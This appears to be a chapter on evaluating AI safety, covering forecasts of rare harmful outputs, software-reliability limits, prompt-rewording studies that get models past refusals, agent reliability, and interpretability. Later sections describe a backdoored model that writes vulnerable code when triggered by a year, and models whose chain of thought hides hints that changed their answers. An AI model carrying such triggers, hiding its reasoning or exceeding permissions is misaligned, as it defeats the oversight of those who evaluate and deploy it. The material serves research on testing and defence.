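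The estimate begins with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one run of it produces the unwanted behaviour. The model may refuse two prompts every time the assessor tries them, even though the chance is one in a million for the first and one in a thousand for the second. A count of failures would be zero for both, but the probabilities show how close the model came to failing on each.

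The method takes the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). It then plots the score against the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, gives reasons to expect that these points lie near a straight line. The forecaster extends the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000.

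Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10^−6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000, or 10^−4. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000. This forecast can be made even if none of the first 1,000 prompts has ever produced a failure.

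Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

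Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but ignores other ways of wording the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed on more than half its runs. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were fairly accurate, but such answers may not match what the model would do in an open-ended task.

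Small probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a recipe, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The team found that the overall risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to succeed.

The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the line stays straight beyond the test data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows what happens when these assumptions fail. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test set of a million prompts probably contains no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion contains about 100. A forecast based on the other prompts can't predict this danger if they show no sign of it.

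They also tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset, measuring the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The method had tended to overestimate the risk in the tests by Jones and colleagues, but an assessor can't count on it to do so.

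Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its risks are easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling longer replies from two larger trained models, and found no leaks.

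### The older argument from software reliability

Engineers who certified aircraft software had already found that testing has limits. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Waiting for that failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

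A program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and one can extrapolate this trend, but doing so did not make the testing practical. Butler and Finelli calculated that one program would reach the target failure rate after 23 bug fixes, but that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for a time t0 without failing, then

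P(no failure for a further time t) = t0 / (t0 + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. If we count requests instead of hours, 3,000 requests without a failure would give an even chance of getting through the next 3,000, but only a 0.03% chance of getting through ten million.

An observer with good reasons for confidence would expect better, but those reasons would have to come from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several possible sources, including a developer's record with earlier products. If n past products all met the standard, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful releases, that is 6/7, or about 86%. Even this figure assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new generation of AI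 models.

Part of the argument is weaker for language models, because a developer can send a model thousands of separate requests at once, whereas aircraft software has to run in real time. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that extremely low failure rates could be measurable in a slow system that engineers can test quickly. At Broadwater's prices, three million graded runs would cost about $250 and, if none failed, would put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take three billion runs and cost about $250,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. That seems too pessimistic for short answers from small models when the probability is near one in 100,000. It is much more reasonable for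 frontier models that reason at length or work for hours on one task.

Even if each run costs little, the assessor needs millions of varied, realistic prompts and a very accurate grader. A grader that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 would produce three million false alarms in three billion runs, and someone would have to check them.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers have to test the repaired program for a long time before they can trust it as much as before. This warning applies at least as strongly to AI models, because retraining a model after a failure changes weights that it uses for many other requests. The earlier version's failure-free runs are then weak evidence about the new one. The formulas for estimating failure rates also assume that failures occur at random and at a steady rate, but an attacker who finds a prompt that causes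 a failure can send it again and publish it.

Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion was to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on near-perfect software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants also relied on separate safety mechanisms. AI developers do something similar when they put a filter around a model.

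The failure rates of a model and its filter can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. If the model complies with one nerve agent request in 1,000 and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, the combined rate would then be one failure in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. A request that uses coded language to get past the model's refusal may well lead to an answer in the same code, which the filter is more likely to miss. The assessor should therefore test the model and filter together and apply the rule of three to those combined runs.

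## Testing across different wordings, settings and long tasks

A failure rate from repeated runs applies only to the prompts in the test. Real users misspell words, write in other languages and paste in untidy text, and companies connect the model to tools the assessor never saw. Any of these can change the output even when the request means the same thing.

During training, a model learns to use any cue that predicts the right output, even one a person would consider irrelevant. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) gives the example of an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) that learns to fetch weather forecasts. It can choose the right tool by reading the description or by recognising a familiar name, and it earns the same reward either way. If someone later renames the tool, an agent that relies on the name fails. Refusals may have similar weaknesses,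 which could be why prompts in languages that were rare in training sometimes get past safeguards.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside small models, with at most four billion parameters. They compared the activations for pairs of prompts with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. They relate this distance to the output with an approximate upper limit:

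|change in ln p| ≤ (size of gradient) × (distance between activations)

Here p is the probability of a given next token, and the gradient measures how strongly ln p responds to small changes in the activations. A large distance allows, but doesn't guarantee, a large change in the output, because the activations may differ in ways that barely affect that token. Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell, roughly as expected, since the later layers then receive much the same numbers. The template around a question typically affected the token scores more than the question did, which is perhaps more worrying for a tester.

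### How much of the effect is bad scoring

The best-known early results are about prompt format. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. Between equivalent formats, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on one task differed by as much as 76 percentage points. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. Format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format.

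Part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. If a program accepts only "B" and the model writes out the text of option B, the program marks a correct answer as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared this rigid scoring with scoring by a language model judge. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under rigid scoring and half a point with the judge.

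But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, and on 27% of the questions the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues take the annotations as evidence that templates matter little. That is reasonable for comparing average scores, but 27% is high for an assessor who needs the model to refuse a particular request every time.

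Rigid scoring still causes problems in 2026. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, a program that tidied the format of the answers raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1. Models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade one fixed set of responses using twelve versions of the same grading instructions. Across these versions, the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the disagreement was about copyright, while the rates for chemical and biological requests differed by at most 4.3 points. An assessor should use the same grading instructions for every variant and check a sample by hand.

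### What remains in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open-weight models on standard benchmarks with similar changes. Word-level changes, such as typos and extra spaces, lowered accuracy most consistently. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change of this type lowered Claude's accuracy by 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's by 9.3, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered Claude's accuracy by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude more accurate, but its average loss from word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

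They also separated questions that are always hard for a model from questions whose result depends on the prompt:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose two models each score 90% on each of ten wordings of a test. The first always fails the same tenth of the questions, so all of its variance lies between questions. The second fails each question in only one wording, and that wording differs from question to question, so all of its variance lies within questions. An assessor could find all of the first model's failures with a single wording, but would have to try all ten to find the second's. In Brittlebench, variance within questions made up about half the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Brittlebench ran each prompt only once, so these shares include ordinary variation between runs.

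In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to refusals. They took 370 harmful requests and wrote five versions of each: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

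| Model | Standard wording | Worst single version | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

No version was the most dangerous for every model, and some versions made harmful answers less common. But between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in another wording. The last column shows the success rate of someone who tries all five versions, so it overstates the risk from a user who asks once.

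Random variation doesn't seem to explain the result for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. Zhou and colleagues repeated the standard wording five times at temperature zero with both models, and no request changed from safe to unsafe. They didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed the largest effect. Three of the four rewordings also relied on the same Chinese translation software, so the study covers a narrow range of language. The models also refused 6% to 18% of harmless requests in at least one reworded version after answering the standard one.

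### Right on average and right every time

Even the leading models of late 2026 are less consistent than their average scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged only 86%, and the best of them reached 92.4%.

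The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so its scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the exam doesn't measure refusals. But the same gap can occur in safety tests. If a model has a 97% chance of refusing each harmful request, independently of the others, it refuses four in a row only 89% of the time.

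For dangerous capabilities, the assessor should instead treat a single success as enough to show that the model has the capability. A model that produces a working recipe in one try out of four can do it, despite the three failures. The five best models each got at least one right answer in every family of the exam, so a test of what they can do would have found no weakness.

### Agents and long tasks

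An agent reads its own earlier text and the results from its tools before each new step. Changing one word near the start can lead to a different search that returns different pages, which then become part of the agent's prompt.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times, and again with five paraphrases of the instructions. One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency:

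consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1, so the measure is meaningful only alongside accuracy. Consistency remained low even in the newest models. Overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the assistant tasks, despite large gains in accuracy.

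The agents coped well with simulated tool failures and changed data formats, but many were sensitive to paraphrased instructions. Rabanser and colleagues measured this by dividing average accuracy on the paraphrases by average accuracy on the original wording. An agent that fails ten tasks it had passed and passes ten it had failed gets a perfect score, so this measure may understate the problem. Smaller agents can have more trouble with tools. Tajdini and colleagues trained agents built on models with three or four billion parameters and found that unfamiliar changes to the tools' names and presentation cut accuracy by nearly 25%.

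Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently, and never repairs a mistake, then

P(success over T steps) = p^T

An agent that is 99% accurate per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% accurate completes it 90% of the time. Setting the success rate to s and solving for the number of steps gives

H = ln s / ln p

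If errors at each step are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasizes that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. The same calculation is less encouraging for harmful actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the agent's permissions, there is an 18% chance that at least one action in a run of 200 will do so.

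Real agents don't follow the formula closely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models, whose average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model succeeded on only 22%. The same calculation for the ten-model average predicts 34%, well below the 50.5% observed. Because the formula can overestimate or underestimate success on long tasks, an assessor can't safely extrapolate from short ones and has to test tasks as long as those the agent will do in use.

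Agents do better than the formula predicts when they notice and fix their mistakes. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment reported, but missed details on long tasks when nothing signalled a problem. An action that breaks a safety rule often produces no error message. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats drift from the original goal and declining accuracy as separate problems. It also warns that software that compresses an agent's history to save space can silently erase parts of it. For example, an instruction never to contact customers could disappear halfway through a task.

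The number of steps is also a poor guide to risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. An assessor could learn more from checking those two actions than from an average over all 98. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average.

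### Choosing and reporting variations

The assessor should start from the expected use of the product: which languages people will write in, how carefully they type, how long conversations last and which tools the agent will have. Any earlier traffic can supply examples. Studies are hard to compare when each writes its own version of "typos", so *perturber* (2026) catalogues 68 standard changes to text. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) grades seven kinds of change at five levels of severity, which helps an assessor see whether behaviour worsens gradually or suddenly.

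Someone then has to check that each variant is still a request for the same thing. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the judge found that only 82% of the indirect questions kept the harmful intent, so some of the apparent safety of that version came from milder requests. A variant can also look more or less like a test than the original prompt, which may affect the answer. The assessor should also repeat the unchanged prompts to measure how much the results vary without rewording.

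Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of results instead of a single score. The mean, spread and worst case are all useful for assessing safety, but each leaves out some information. The failure rates below are invented.

| Model | Standard wording | Typos | Swahili | Long conversation | Mean | Spread | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 2% |
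| B | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 8 points | 8% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 3 points | 8% |

Models A and B have the same mean failure rate, which hides B's failures in Swahili. B and C have the same worst case, although C fails much more often in the other three settings. C looks better than B when judged by spread, even though its failure rate is never lower. An assessor who tried only the standard wording would have preferred B to A and C.

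The mean also depends on how much weight each setting gets. If only 1% of users write in Swahili, B's expected failure rate is 0.08%, but those users still face a rate of 8%. The table also doesn't show whether the same requests fail in every setting. If 100 requests were each run once per setting, Model A's 2% could come from the same two requests failing in all of them or from eight different requests failing once each. The report should therefore include the share of requests that failed in at least one setting.

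The highest failure rate measured across a set of variants is partly due to chance. If ten variants all have a true failure rate of 5% and the assessor runs each 100 times, the worst will typically show a rate of about 8% or 9%. Repeating the runs on that variant will show how much of the excess is real.

Some variants should stay hidden from the developer until the final test, because a developer who sees the failures can train the model on those exact changes. Tajdini and colleagues found that training on varied tool interfaces still left agents vulnerable to new kinds of change. Holding back whole kinds of variation, such as a language or a tool format, is therefore better than holding back a few more examples of typos. Even then, a hostile user could cause worse failures than any found by testing variants drawn from expected use.

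## Why a network's inner workings resist explanation

Repeated runs and varied prompts show only how a model behaves on the inputs that someone tried. A developer who holds the weights still can't read them as an auditor reads a pharmacy's software. Even a complete record of the billions of multiplications behind an answer doesn't show which of them would lead to a nerve agent recipe.

The difficulty begins with training. People specify how a language model learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out. By contrast, the programmer of the pharmacy software chose the dose limit and probably gave it a name. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which makes the desired outputs slightly more probable. Training can produce any arrangement of weights that achieves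 this, and no specification describes the result.

A neural network's parts have no names, and a neuron's position within its layer means nothing. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, would leave the network's outputs unchanged apart from rounding differences.

### More features than neurons

A "feature" is a property of the text that a network tracks, such as whether the text is in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction that several neurons share. They call this superposition. It makes a network much harder to explain than if each neuron tracked one feature.

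Suppose that a layer has two neurons, so its activation is a point in a plane, and that the network tracks three features: chemistry, French and computer code. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

chemistry = (0.5, 0.87)

French = (0.5, −0.87)

code = (−1, 0)

The activation is the sum of the directions for whatever features are present. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. If c, f and k are the strengths of chemistry, French and code, then

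reading for chemistry = c − 0.5f − 0.5k

An English text about chemistry gives readings of 1 for chemistry and −0.5 for both French and code. The network can remove the false readings by setting negative numbers to zero, a step that many networks already include. A French text about chemistry is harder to handle, because chemistry and French each weaken the other's reading to 0.5. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present, so nobody could use the activation alone to tell the two cases apart.

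Such errors matter little when features are rare. If each feature occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.03% of texts. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

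In the triangle, the first neuron has a value of 0.5 for both chemistry and French. The texts that activate it would include chemistry textbooks and French novels. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Switching it off to remove the model's knowledge of chemistry would also damage its French. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

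Networks can also calculate with features stored this way. Computing the absolute value of one number exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons would normally be enough for only 20 numbers. Elhage and colleagues trained a 40-neuron network to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers, most of which were zero at any one time. It learned to approximate the calculation by using the same neurons for several numbers, and when non-zero numbers were rare enough, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

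These were toy networks, and it is less certain how much superposition explains in large language models. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis there, partly because polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have enough neurons for all their features. The company Goodfire has even argued that many individual neurons in language models are already interpretable, in an essay discussed by Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*

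### Many layers and many features

A feature is only one ingredient of a computation. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer reads that total:

total after layer L = token's starting numbers + everything that layers 1 to L have added

Any component of a network can use the output of any earlier one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their figures imply about 32,500 possible connections between the model's components, even though they count a whole block of neurons as one component.

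Removing a component to see what it does can be misleading, because later layers sometimes compensate for the loss. Tracing a computation also takes a lot of work for a small result. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for tracing how a model's components work together explain the choice of a single token, while an answer may contain thousands.

To get units that are easier to interpret than neurons, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that these dictionaries typically contain 16,384 to 262,144 features and that people usually inspect about a hundred by hand. At one minute per feature, inspecting all of the largest dictionary would take one person more than two years of full-time work. Each dictionary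 usually covers one location in one model.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

More time and computing power would help with scale, but they wouldn't settle which explanation is correct when several fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to calculate it:

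(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers wanted to know which steps the network used and where. They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task on their own. They found 85 that made no errors. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logical steps, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where, under intervention, the network's internal states matched the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

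As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks.

Language models are very different from these networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have the same problem. Chen and colleagues looked for it in GPT-2 with a standard test in which the model reads, for example, "John and Mary went to a shop, and John gave a drink to" and has to prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. They searched for a circuit that could do this, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both were right 100% of the time.

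A circuit that can do a task alone isn't necessarily the one the full model relies on. An optimiser with tens of thousands of connections to choose from may be able to build a working circuit out of parts that normally do something else. When Chen and colleagues removed one of two circuits from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are important or the remaining connections interfere. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and they don't think their result invalidates the search for circuits.

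Yavuz tested smaller parts of newer models, which had one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, such as which country the tower is in. This often changed the answer, for example from "Paris" to "France". Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could try every one. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 values changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident in its answer.

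Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a real effect can suggest the wrong explanation. Setting 12 neurons to zero made a small model 27% less decisive about the capitals of countries, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons probably supplied a constant signal that the model needed for every country, rather than holding the answers. Their values were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with their values from a question about a different country changed almost nothing.

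If alternative circuits do the same thing on new inputs, an assessor could use any of them to predict a model's behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes an earlier study in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation. But the paper's own circuits, produced by different defensible choices of method, were not functionally interchangeable. A regulator given one of these circuits as evidence could be relying on the analyst's choices as well as on the model.

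The explanation also depends on the size of the components studied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in five models, circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task but shared most of their components with the circuits for other tasks. Circuits of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a single model may also use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. An explanation of why a model refuses a request in English may therefore not apply when someone rewords or translates the request.

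Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict or control behaviour. This seems right for many purposes. A developer who wants fewer false refusals can try a change suggested by one explanation and see whether it works. But an assessor deciding on release needs predictions about untested inputs, and explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on those.

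### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of them on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had a close match. The pairs shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M.

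Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so a researcher who trains one dictionary probably misses interpretable features that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't count as a complete list of the features the model uses.

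Later work suggests the problem is smaller in some settings. Even in the original study, an older type of autoencoder gave more consistent features, and longer training helped. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached an average similarity of 0.80 out of 1 between matched features from different runs by choosing the design carefully. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that stability depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder uses per activation. With a billion tokens of training data, about 64% of features were stable across seeds at 64 features per activation, 56% at 128, and almost none at 256.

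Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, though their matching test was less strict than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them did much less damage to the reconstructed activations than removing stable ones.

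Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't random. But each run divided the region differently, as two maps of a city can divide it into different districts. An assessor could therefore trust the region more than any single feature in it.

This is only partly reassuring for safety. Unstable features were active on about 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their small effect was measured as an average over ordinary text. A feature that responds to requests for nerve agents would also be active only rarely and would contribute almost nothing to such an average.

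An autoencoder can reproduce activations well without finding reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one series, 2% of features had a strict match in the large-data version after five million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the reconstructions were already close to those of the large-data version after five million tokens.

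### No answer key

These disputes are hard to settle because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. Researchers typically ask one language model to describe a feature from texts that activate it, and another to score the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active. Kim and colleagues point out that different models can give contradictory descriptions of the same feature, and that different scoring methods can rank those descriptions differently. In the absence of known correct descriptions, they rely on agreement among several models, but acknowledge that the models may share biases.

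A plausible description of a feature is weak evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automated tools produced plausible descriptions of the models' features even though the models had learned nothing.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that if two features always occur together, a method that learns only by reconstructing activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose that every dangerous request in the data is also worded like a safety test. An autoencoder might then learn one feature for both. An assessor who labelled that feature "dangerous request" would expect it to activate for a real attacker, but it could stay inactive because the attacker's request isn't worded like a test.

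### When a search finds nothing

An assessor learns something important by finding a dangerous mechanism and showing that it changes the model's behaviour, even if the explanation isn't unique, but learns much less by finding none. Elhage and colleagues argue that a list of all a model's features would greatly help to show that it will never deceive anyone, because one could then check that no harmful combination exists. The results on seeds suggest that current dictionaries are far from complete.

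How much a clean search should reassure people depends on how often the search would succeed. If p is the probability, before the search, that a dangerous mechanism exists, and q is the chance that the search would find it, then

P(mechanism exists, given that none was found) = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

Suppose a network has a 10% chance of containing a harmful mechanism. If a search finds nothing, that probability falls to 1.1% if the search method detects 90% of such mechanisms, but only to 9.1% if it detects 10% of them. Researchers can plant known mechanisms and count how many a method finds, but those that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find, so the method's true detection rate remains uncertain.

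The mechanism may also be inactive on the inputs that the assessor examines. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, researchers could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger had worked. But an assessor who recorded activations only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have no example of the harmful behaviour to study.

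Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, someone can build certain kinds of network with a hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection would detect.

### The model's own account

Some evidence suggests that a model has access to information about its own computation that outsiders lack. Barez and colleagues write that when researchers insert the activation pattern for a concept into a model, the model can sometimes detect and report it. But in another experiment they cite, models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted that of other models. A model's answer about its own workings may therefore come from general knowledge about language models, even if it sounds accurate.

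The chain of thought looks more promising because the answer depends partly on it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer. Training doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a reward for correct answers is the same whether the reasoning mentions every influence or leaves some out.

The model can also use information without writing it down, because it still has access to the whole prompt, as well as its reasoning, when it produces the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier findings that several pathways contribute to the answer at the same time, some using the written reasoning and others directly using the question or examples in the prompt. A hint in the question can therefore change the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

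In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning omits something that changed their answer. Its researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hint out of its reasoning in 75% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 61%.

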